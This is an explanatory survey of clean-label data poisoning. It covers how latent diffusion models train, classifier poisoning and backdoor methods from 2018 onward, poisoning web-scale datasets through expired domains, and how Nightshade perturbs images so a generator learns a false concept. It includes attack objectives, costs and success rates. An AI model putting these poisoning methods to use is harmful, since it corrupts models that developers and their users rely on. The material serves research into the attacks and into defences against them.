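# Clean-label poisoning of large text-to-image diffusion models

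## How image generators learn from captioned images, and what poisoning means

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most of the large ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, many of them copied from the public web. In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples to the collection so that a model trained on them draws the wrong thing, such as a cat when a user asks for a dog. In a clean-label attack, the bad examples have accurate captions. A person checking one would see what looks like an ordinary photo of a dog with the caption "a photo of a dog", because the harm comes from small changes to the pixels. Researchers developed clean-label attacks on image classifiers from 2018 and extended them to image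 generators in 2023 with an attack named Nightshade.

In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) claim that clean-label attacks on diffusion models are stealthier than attacks that mislabel images, because their captions are accurate. They also claim that clean-label attacks "require white-box access to the diffusion model itself", meaning knowledge of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Both claims are harder to judge than they look, because a diffusion model consists of several networks and training usually changes only one of them.

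### One photo and its caption

Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models, uses a design called latent diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for training. Suppose a developer is training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a 512-by-512-pixel photo of a dog with the caption "a photo of a dog".

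The photo first goes into the image encoder, one half of a network called a variational autoencoder (VAE). The other half, the decoder, turns the encoder's output back into a picture. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and outputs four numbers for each remaining position. The photo's 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values become 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. These numbers are the latent, written $z_0$.

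Next the training program spoils the latent with random noise. In the standard scheme each step $t$ scales the latent down slightly, by $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$, and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. The steps compose, so the program can jump to any of them at once:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$. At an early step the dog's latent is nearly intact. By the last one almost nothing of it survives. The program picks $t$ at random for each example.

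Meanwhile a text encoder turns the caption $y$ into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, written $\tau(y)$. A third network, the denoiser, then receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption vectors, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, captions, noise and steps:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

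Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\theta$ its weights. Since $z_t$ mixes the latent and the noise in known proportions, a good estimate of the noise also gives a good estimate of the clean latent. A denoiser with a low loss on many such pairs has in effect learned to associate the word "dog" in a caption with the latents of dog photos. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, repeatedly applies the denoiser conditioned on the user's prompt, and passes the final latent through the decoder.

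The caption enters the denoiser through layers called cross-attention. Every position in the latent grid produces a query vector, and every word of the caption produces a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^T$ scores each position against each word. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives a blend of the words' value vectors, mixed using these weights. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots the weights as maps over the generated picture. For the prompt "a photo of bird", the weights for the word "bird" are highest where the bird appears. Words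 and visual features become linked in this part of the model, so a wrong link can form here.

The denoiser trains only on latents, and its loss includes no pixels, so some developers run the image encoder once over the whole dataset and then train without it. *FullFlow* (2026) describes encoding about 280,000 images in advance, saving the latents to disk, and not loading the VAE during training. If a photo of a dog happened to yield the latent of a cat, the denoiser would have no other information with which to correct the mistake.

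### The encoders stay as they are

Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder first, separately, then reuse it for any number of diffusion models. Its training objectives reward faithful reconstruction of images but do not explicitly limit how far a deliberately computed change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, can move the latent. Clean-label attacks on these models exploit the lack of such a limit.

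In their text-to-image experiments, Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead used a fixed, pretrained text encoder, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Ding and colleagues keep both encoders fixed in all their experiments, whether they train a model from scratch or from an earlier version. This helps an attacker because a fixed encoder gives the same latent for the same image before, during and after training. Anyone with a copy of the encoder can therefore work out in advance what the denoiser will receive, apart from the effects of resizing and cropping.

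Models in 2026 keep the same arrangement but change most of the components. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes the usual three parts, with a transformer as the denoiser and a VAE that "is never changed". The paper's own method retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone, so keeping the text encoder fixed is only a convention. The loss has also changed, because all the models the paper considers use flow matching, which mixes the latent and noise linearly, $x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, and trains the denoiser to predict the difference $\epsilon - x_0$. This target includes the latent $x_0$, so the denoiser depends on the VAE's encoder as much as before. One current model, FLUX.2-klein, stores 32 numbers per latent position, compared with four in Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to *ImageTTS* (2026), and processes text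 and image in shared attention layers instead of using separate cross-attention. For a 512-by-512-pixel image, its latent still has a sixth as many numbers as the image.

Not all diffusion models use a frozen encoder. In *SpeeDiff*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) train the VAE and the denoiser together from scratch, so the encoder changes during training. Other researchers drop the encoder and train directly on pixels. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, still call latent diffusion the de facto paradigm for large text-to-image systems. In their matched comparison on more than 20 billion image-text pairs, a model trained on pixels learned more slowly and did not catch up with the same amount of compute. They eventually chose to train on latents first and then switch to pixels, so even their pixel model relied on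 an encoder early in training.

### How much data, and whose

The effect of a given number of poisoned images depends on the size of the training job, which varies widely. Training from scratch begins with random weights in the denoiser. Stable Diffusion v1-1 was trained for 237,000 steps on small images and then 194,000 on larger ones, drawn from a set of 170 million. Continued training updates a finished model on new data. Version 1.5 is version 1.2 trained for another 595,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or about 1.2 billion image viewings, with many repeats. Fine-tuning can be much smaller. *DreamBooth* (2022) teaches a model one particular subject, such as somebody's own dog, from three to five photos, so a single poisoned photo is at least a fifth of the data. Artists can use tools such as Glaze and Mist to try to stop small fine-tuning jobs like this from copying their style. Ding and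 colleagues rightly distinguish these tools from attacks on general-purpose models, where the poison has to compete with everything else the model has learned about dogs.

The large collections come from the web. LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, is a list of about five billion image addresses, each with a caption taken from the web page's HTML, often from the image's alternative text. (Developers of newer models mostly have a machine rewrite the captions.) The list doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on it later downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time.

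Anyone can buy an expired domain name and serve new images from its old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a dataset an attacker could control this way. In August 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller list of the same kind, had addresses on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the list, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the download requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

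They also tested whether this kind of access does any damage. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, a network that scores how well an image and a text match. The model put a chosen image into the class the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. This result for CLIP does not show how many images it takes to corrupt a generator, but the same method can be used to poison a generator's training data. The attacker cannot edit the captions, which are stored in the published list, but can still create a false pair by changing the picture behind a true caption.

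Nobody seems to have used expired domains this way. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found nothing malicious. Six of the ten datasets have since added checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, but these also reject images that websites have merely resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Checksums also can't detect changes made to an image before the dataset's makers first recorded it. An attacker can therefore post altered pictures on an ordinary website and wait for the next crawl, without needing an expired domain, though there is no guarantee that anyone will collect them.

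### A false caption or a false latent

If an attacker wants a model to draw cats when users ask for dogs, "dog" is the poisoned concept and "cat" is the destination concept. The simple method is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker captions photos of cats "a photo of a dog" and gets many such pairs into the training data. The denoiser receives cat latents together with the word "dog" and learns to associate the two.

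A clean-label attack aims to deliver nearly the same training signal with an honest caption. The attacker takes a photo of a dog, $x_{\text{dog}}$, and computes a small change $\delta$ to its pixels, called a perturbation, so that

$$\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{dog}} + \delta) \approx \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{cat}}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the image encoder. A limit on the size or visibility of $\delta$, the perturbation budget, keeps the picture looking like a dog to a person. It also keeps the match between the two latents imperfect, so each clean-label sample tends to carry a weaker version of the lesson. Ding and colleagues define the two kinds in the same way, with a bird and a chandelier: either a real chandelier bearing the caption "bird", or a slightly altered bird whose latent resembles a chandelier's.

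*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of a related attack, observes that dirty-label poison is more likely to be caught and filtered out because its text and images don't match, and that clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch. A person comparing the picture with the caption would see no mismatch, but a program might still find one, depending on what it computes from the pixels. The perturbation may also leave traces of its own.

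### Four powers an attacker may have

An attacker may be able to change images, write captions, read a network's weights, or change the training code, and can have any of these abilities without the others. The buyer of expired domains changes only images. Ding and colleagues also allow their attacker to alter captions, although most of their poison is clean-label. An attacker who writes captions can still produce clean-label poison, because a pair is clean-label if its final caption is accurate, no matter who wrote it.

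An attacker who can change the training code has much more power than one who can only publish images on a website. Several early attacks on diffusion models planted backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Ding and colleagues point out that these attacks assume the attacker can alter the diffusion process or the loss function directly. An insider could do this, as could someone who hands out a doctored model.

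Being able to read a model's weights is a form of attacker knowledge, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists separately from capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with unrestricted access to the target model's parameters, architecture and source code, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only the finished images. These categories are too coarse for a latent diffusion model, which has an image encoder, a text encoder and a denoiser, because a company can publish one of these and keep another secret. To compute $\delta$ with the formula above, an attacker needs gradients through the image encoder (how its output shifts as each pixel changes) but does not need the denoiser's weights.

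This makes "white-box access to the diffusion model itself" an ambiguous requirement. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wu and colleagues write more narrowly that clean-label attacks need knowledge of the "feature space" of the model in training, which in a latent diffusion model is a property of the image encoder. *The Alignment Illusion* describes Nightshade as working without access to the internal training pipeline. Both accounts could be true of an attacker who has a copy of the encoder but has never seen the denoiser, the training code or the rest of the data. How demanding the requirement is then depends on whether the encoder is public, which models share it, and whether poison computed on a different encoder still works.

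## 2018 to 2022: classifiers poisoned with correctly labelled images

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fish". Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, much as the image encoder of a diffusion model turns it into a latent. The last layer divides the space of features into regions, one for each label. The earliest clean-label attacks required exact knowledge of the victim model's weights, and much of the progress up to 2022 came from removing that requirement.

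### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photo of a fish as a dog. The attacker can't alter this photo, called the target image, and can't write false labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary dog photo, the base image $b$, and search for the picture

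$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives a picture's features and $t$ is the target image. The second term keeps the pixels close to the base image, so that a person would still label the result "dog". The first term brings its features close to those of the fish. The number $\beta$ sets how much the first goal may cost the second. Nightshade uses the same idea with the generator's image encoder in place of $f$.

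Before retraining, the network would classify this altered dog photo as a fish. But the photo enters the training set with the label "dog", so training shifts the last layer's boundary until the photo lies on the dog side. The fish photo has almost the same features and isn't in the training set, so nothing in the loss keeps it on the fish side, and the retrained network classifies it as a dog.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a published network. They kept every layer fixed except the last, which they retrained on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and a single poison image. In 1,099 runs, each with a different target image, the classifier always gave the target the attacker's label. Its median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The setting favoured the attacker because the last layer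 had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attacker also knew InceptionV3's exact weights, though not the other training pictures. The researchers considered access to the weights realistic because developers often build on the same few published networks.

When the researchers instead retrained the whole network, a single poison sample failed. They used a small classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photos in ten classes, and tried to pass off an airplane as a frog. Retraining changed the early layers and hardly moved the last layer's boundary. The perturbation had exploited flaws in how the early layers extract features, and training on the altered frog with its correct label repaired those flaws. The altered frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed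 where they were.

To prevent this repair, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target image, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images before computing the perturbations. About 60% of attempts to make the classifier label a bird as a dog then succeeded. With airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the airplanes that the classifier was already least sure about. In a test on one target, the attack failed without the blending, without the computed perturbation, or with only one base image. The overlay is often hard to recognise in a picture 32 pixels wide, but a dog image with 30% of a bird mixed in is barely a clean-label sample.

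Latent diffusion training usually leaves the image encoder fixed, so training on poisoned images cannot correct the encoder's flaws. In this respect, a generator resembles the classifier with only its last layer retrained. The similarity is limited because a denoiser has far more weights than one linear layer and usually learns from far more images.

### Surrounding the target

A collision computed on one network is usually not a collision on another, because each network has its own feature space. An attacker without the victim's weights could train several surrogate models and look for a picture that collides with the target in all of them. But each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, and the search tends to match them by making parts of the target visible in the picture. In one example from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang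 and colleagues, 2019), a fish's tail is visible in what should have been a photo of a hook.

Their own attack, Convex Polytope, asks for less. It spreads several poison samples around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(t) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1.$$

If a linear last layer gives all the poison samples the label "ship", it also gives that label to every point between them. The poison samples can therefore stay fairly far from the target, and the weights $c_j$ can differ from one surrogate to the next. The attacker needs training data similar to the victim's, but does not need the victim's weights or outputs.

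Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates and five poisoned ship images, which made up 1% of the data for retraining the last layer, to get a frog classified as a ship. They tested eight victim networks, two of which had architectures that none of the surrogates shared. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each network, while Convex Polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more on most. Retraining the whole network cut the success rate almost to zero. Surrounding the target in the features of several layers, instead of just the last, raised it above 60% for architectures that the surrogates covered. GoogLeNet, which was built quite differently from the surrogates, remained very hard to poison.

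Convex Polytope stops improving once the target is just inside the region between the poison samples, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) sets every weight $c_j$ to $1/k$, which pushes the target to the centre. This removes the search for the weights and cut the time for one run from 1,002 minutes to 47. When victims retrained the whole network, the new attack succeeded 18 percentage points more often on average, and 27 points more often with an added randomisation step.

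In most of these tests, however, the surrogates had been trained on the same images as the victim's feature extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the two on separate images, the success rates of both attacks fell to 20–25%, and centring the target hardly helped. Knowing the victim's training data can therefore partly compensate for not having its weights.

### Networks trained from scratch

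Surrounding a target only makes sense if there is already a feature space to surround it in. A victim who starts from random weights has none yet, so the attacker has to predict how the poison will affect the whole training run. Formally, the attacker chooses poison samples $X_p$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big),$$

the loss for giving the target the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$, where $\theta^*(X_p)$ are the weights that result from training on data containing $X_p$. Solving this exactly would mean differentiating through every step of training, which is infeasible for a deep network.

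Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, compute poison by looking only two training steps ahead. They do this for 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restart each from new random weights once it has trained long enough, so that the poison doesn't fit just one training run. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 40–90% of attacks succeeded on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and classes. Feature collision never succeeded in this test. The attacker has the training pictures but not the victim's weights. Poison computed on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on other architectures, although poison computed on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings.

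A much cheaper method came from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*. If the attacker could put the target image into the training data with the wrong label, it would produce a certain gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. They perturb correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of the mislabelled target and $g_p$ for the summed gradient of the poison samples, they minimise

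$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_p \rVert},$$

which is zero when the two directions agree. The method needs one pretrained surrogate and the pictures to be poisoned, not the full training set. In most of their tests the attacker also knows the victim's architecture, but not its starting weights or the order in which it sees the data.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and under 4% for Bullseye Polytope. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photos, it succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the data poisoned.

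Poison succeeded less often against architectures it had not been computed on. On a standard test with smaller perturbations, poison computed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Adding VGG11 and MobileNet-V2 to the surrogates raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, but this no longer measured transfer to an unseen architecture. Random cropping and flipping during the victim's training also reduced success, to 32.5% for poison that always worked on unaltered pictures. Geiping and colleagues raised that figure to 91% by including the same random changes when computing the poison.

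### The same attacks under common conditions

These success rates come from different datasets, networks and perturbation budgets, so they are a poor guide to which attack is best. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues first recreated the original experiments and got success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for Convex Polytope. Then they changed one detail at a time. Random crops and flips during training cut the rates to 51% and 19% respectively. Mirroring the target image, which doesn't change what object a person sees, reduced feature collision's rate to 7%. They also found that some of the supposedly clean poison images were visibly altered, including a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

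They then set up a common test in which no pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, the program chose targets and base images at random, and the attacker received the weights of one network. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, known network (CIFAR-10) | Last layer retrained, unseen networks (CIFAR-10) | Trained from scratch (CIFAR-10) | Trained from scratch (TinyImageNet) |
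|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | 32 |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths when the attacker did not know the victim's network. On TinyImageNet, the success rate fell similarly, from 100% to 10.5%. Under these conditions, attacks on classifiers succeeded far more often when the attacker knew the weights, though they could still work without that knowledge.

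The test probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues supplied a single surrogate network, while Zhu and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues used 12 to 18 and allowed changes to the images about three times as large. When Geiping and colleagues ran the from-scratch test, moving from one surrogate to a mixed set of six raised the average success rate from 30% to 41%.

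### Why a correct label weakens the poison

An attacker who controls the labels has a much easier job. To make a classifier call the fish in a particular photo a dog, the attacker often only needs to add that photo to the training data with the label "dog". The photo contradicts its label, so it has a large effect on training.

A correctly labelled image usually changes a classifier much less than a mislabelled one. With the usual classification loss, $-\log p_y$, the gradient on the assigned label's score has magnitude $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for a correctly labelled photo of a dog, the magnitude is 0.01. If the same photo is labelled "fish" and the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.01, the magnitude is 0.99. The model therefore learns very little from anything an attacker hides in the correctly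 labelled photo, because it can already predict the label from the dog.

Feature collision gets around this by making the picture look mislabelled to the network, as far as the perturbation budget allows.

The problem is clearest for backdoors, which in a classifier are triggered by a pattern added to the picture. A dirty-label attacker puts the trigger on pictures of all sorts and labels them all "dog", so only the trigger predicts the label. With correct labels, the trigger can go only on dogs, and training mostly links the label to the dogs' natural features. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that an arbitrary trigger was ineffective on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker poisoned around 70% of the class. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' common test, neither of the two clean-label backdoors exceeded a 10% success rate in any setting.

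Earlier clean-label backdoors tried to make the model learn an arbitrary trigger. Zeng and colleagues instead compute a trigger that a surrogate model treats as strong evidence for the chosen class, so the trigger reinforces what the victim's model is learning about that class. The attacker needs example pictures of the chosen class and some related public pictures, but no data from the other classes and no access to the victim's network. On Tiny-ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training data made the model give the attacker's label to 85.81% of test pictures containing the trigger. Earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72% with the same amount of poison, even with access to the whole training set. A simple frequency-based detector could spot the fine, rapidly varying detail in the computed trigger, until Zeng and colleagues restricted the trigger to smoother patterns.

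### A trigger designed without any model

By 2026 a backdoor attacker no longer needed even a surrogate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derive their trigger on paper. They look for a fixed pattern $\delta$ that stands out as much as possible from the ways in which natural photos already vary, which they measure as $\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, with $\Sigma$ the covariance of natural images. Estimating $\Sigma$ would take data, so they assume only that neighbouring pixels in photos tend to be similar. For a brightness pattern $g$ with values between −1 and 1, the problem becomes

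$$\max_g \;\; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The best solution makes every pixel differ from its neighbours as much as it can: $g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$, a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. The attacker adds a faint version of it to some pictures of the chosen class and leaves their labels alone.

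The derivation doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the pattern, but in tests, networks learned it very easily. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned pictures with pixel changes of at most 10 out of 255 caused networks to give the attacker's label to 95.72% of triggered test pictures. One poisoned picture was enough for 74%. Narcissus scored 0.53% under the same conditions, which again shows how much these rates depend on the setting. With 100 classes of ImageNet photos, the checkerboard reached 83.76%, but this took 520 poisoned pictures, or 40% of the chosen class. It was also weaker on transformers trained from scratch, reaching 36% on a small vision transformer with 20 poisoned pictures and 54% with 100.

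A clean-label attack on a classifier can therefore succeed without white-box access to any network. However, some resizing averages each two-by-two block of pixels, which would cancel the checkerboard pattern. More importantly, the attacker must add the trigger to the picture that the classifier later receives. Users of a text-to-image model supply words instead of a picture, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

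Defenders still test against the older attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares training pictures with a small set that experts have already checked. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poison samples made by feature collision, Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching, and cut the attacks' success rates to 5% or less while discarding under 2% of the data. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of correctly labelled poison samples. However, the program needs some confirmed poison samples for comparison, which a developer who has never caught an attack won't have.

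## 2023: from mislabelled images to Nightshade

Most successful attacks on classifiers trained from scratch poisoned between 0.05% and 1% of the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and the same percentages of 600 million images would be 300,000 to 6 million. Until 2023, researchers therefore generally assumed that poisoning such a model would take millions of bad samples, more than an outsider could plausibly plant.

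The early backdoors in diffusion models didn't contradict this, because they mostly relied on control over the training process, which someone who can only post pictures on the web doesn't have.

In October 2023, Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued that such a person could still do a lot of damage, and presented Nightshade as proof. Their argument starts from how few training images relate to any given word.

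### Few pictures for each word

A picture captioned "a bridge at dawn" has little effect on how the model draws dogs. Poison that targets only the word "dog" therefore competes mainly with pictures of dogs and similar animals, not with the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues call the scarcity of such pictures concept sparsity.

The Nightshade paper measured how often individual concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B containing about 600 million pictures that a program had rated as visually appealing. It treated the nouns in the captions as concepts and counted the captions that contained each one. Over 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or fewer than 240,000. The words that people put in prompts were not much more common in the captions. Ten words sampled from those most used on Midjourney, a commercial image generator, appeared with 0.07%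 of the pictures on average, and six of the ten appeared with 0.04% or less.

Counting exact words misses some of the images that compete with the poison. A photo captioned "my new puppy", for example, also affects how the model draws dogs. Shan and colleagues therefore did a second count that grouped concepts close together in the feature space of CLIP's text encoder, using a cut-off based on the distances between known synonyms. On this count, over 92% of concepts each had less than 0.2% of the images (1.2 million).

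That is still a lot of pictures for one attacker to outweigh, so concept sparsity alone doesn't make the attack feasible. The attack must also need far less than one poison sample per clean picture, or the poison must enter training when there are few clean pictures of the same concept. Shan and colleagues found some evidence for both.

### The dirty-label baseline

The Nightshade paper first tests the dirty-label attack, which pairs images of the destination concept with captions containing the poisoned word, on four models. One, a latent diffusion model, was trained from scratch on a million images from the Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three were already trained: Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and DeepFloyd. Their training was continued on 100,000 more images from LAION plus the poison. Each attack targeted one of 121 concepts, comprising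 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles.

They prompted the poisoned model for the poisoned concept and used CLIP to sort the generated pictures into the 121 concepts. The attack succeeded if CLIP put a picture under any other concept. They also asked people how well the pictures matched the prompt. On the CLIP measure, even clean models had "success rates" of up to 8%, because CLIP sometimes misclassifies a good picture. The attack success rate in this study therefore measures how often the model failed to draw a dog, whether or not it drew a cat instead.

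The training data for the model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. Adding 500 mislabelled images gave a success rate of 77% when measured with CLIP and 82% when judged by people. With 1,000, the rates were 92% and 98%.

The finished models could be corrupted even though they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 pictures. Roughly one mislabelled picture for every thousand correct ones in the original training was enough, provided that the mislabelled ones came later. With 500 poison samples, the pictures from SDXL showed no obvious effect, but 750 samples gave a success rate of about 85%, and 1,000 gave a rate above 90%.

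This result, obtained without clean labels, already contradicts the belief that poisoning takes millions of samples. The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks at the image-caption pairs will see pictures of cats with captions about dogs.

### How Nightshade makes a sample

Nightshade is meant to need fewer samples and to survive inspection. Shan and colleagues reasoned that poison samples have the most influence when each produces a large gradient and all the gradients point in a similar direction. Random cat photos with random dog captions produce gradients that vary in direction. The captions also mention sofas, owners and beaches, and the cats differ in pose, lighting and background, so much of the effect is spread over other words or cancels out.

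Nightshade first picks the 5,000 real captions containing the word "dog" that the text encoder places closest to the bare concept, and draws at random from those. Captions that are almost entirely about a dog concentrate the damage on that word. Nightshade then pairs each chosen caption with a real photo that matches it, so at this stage every pair is ordinary and correctly labelled.

For the other half of the attack, the attacker generates images, called anchor images, with the prompt "a photo of a cat". Image generators tend to produce typical cats in typical poses, so these images have more in common than cat photos from the web do. The anchor images never go into the training data, because the attacker needs only their latents.

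The program then searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that moves the latent of a dog photo towards that of an anchor image:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta),\, \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{anchor}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta,\, x_{\text{dog}}) < p .$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two latents and $p$ is the perturbation budget, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing the features that a trained network computes from them. At each small step of the search, the program computes gradients through the image encoder to find how changing each pixel value would affect the latent. It then adjusts the pixels to bring the latent closer to the anchor's, and applies a penalty if the picture differs too much from the original.

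The finished sample is the altered dog photo with its original caption. A person who checks the pair finds nothing wrong, but the denoiser receives the word "dog" with a latent that resembles a cat's.

Nightshade's objective is close to the one Shafahi and colleagues used for feature collision in 2018, but it sets a hard limit on visible change instead of penalizing it with a second term. Feature collision made a classifier mislabel one particular photo, while Nightshade changes the images a generator produces for a word, which requires many mutually consistent samples.

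Shan and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they describe the altered pictures as visually identical to the originals. LPIPS limits the overall perceived difference but not the change to any one pixel, which the common test of classifier attacks caps at 8 out of 255. Small changes are also easier to see in a plain sky than in fur or foliage. Software detects the alterations far better than people do, and *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) later detected 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures.

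Nightshade is more potent than the dirty-label baseline, but it also uses better captions and more uniform destination images, so its clean labels may not explain the difference. An attacker could use both without any perturbation by attaching the anchor images to the chosen captions. This dirty-label attack should be at least as strong as Nightshade, because the perturbation only approximates the anchor's latent.

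### Why Glaze doesn't do the same

The same Chicago group had earlier released Glaze, which also alters pictures to mislead a model. Shan and colleagues found that pictures altered by Glaze do not poison a general-purpose model, even in large numbers.

The likely reason is that the pictures Glaze alters share no common error for a large model to learn, either about a subject such as dogs or about painting in general. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how Glaze picks a public-domain style that is neither too similar to the artist's own nor too different from it. Glaze then makes a copy of the artwork in that style, with the colours and composition mostly intact, and uses the copy's features to guide the perturbation. The encoder therefore represents a painting of a dog roughly as it would a painting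 of the same dog by somebody else. The target style also differs from artist to artist.

A small fine-tuning job is different, because the altered pictures can make up a large part of the data and all carry the same artist's name. *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* (Januseva and Zarina, 2025) reports the Glaze team's suggestion that altering a quarter of an artist's online portfolio gives enough protection. That would be a quarter of everything the model learns about the artist's name, a far larger share than anyone could hope to poison for a common word such as "dog".

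### How far a small change can move a latent

Nightshade can only work if a change that people hardly notice moves the latent a long way. This is possible because each number in the latent depends on many pixel values at once. Suppose no pixel value $x_i$ may change by more than $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, the most that one latent number $z_k$ can then change is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right| .$$

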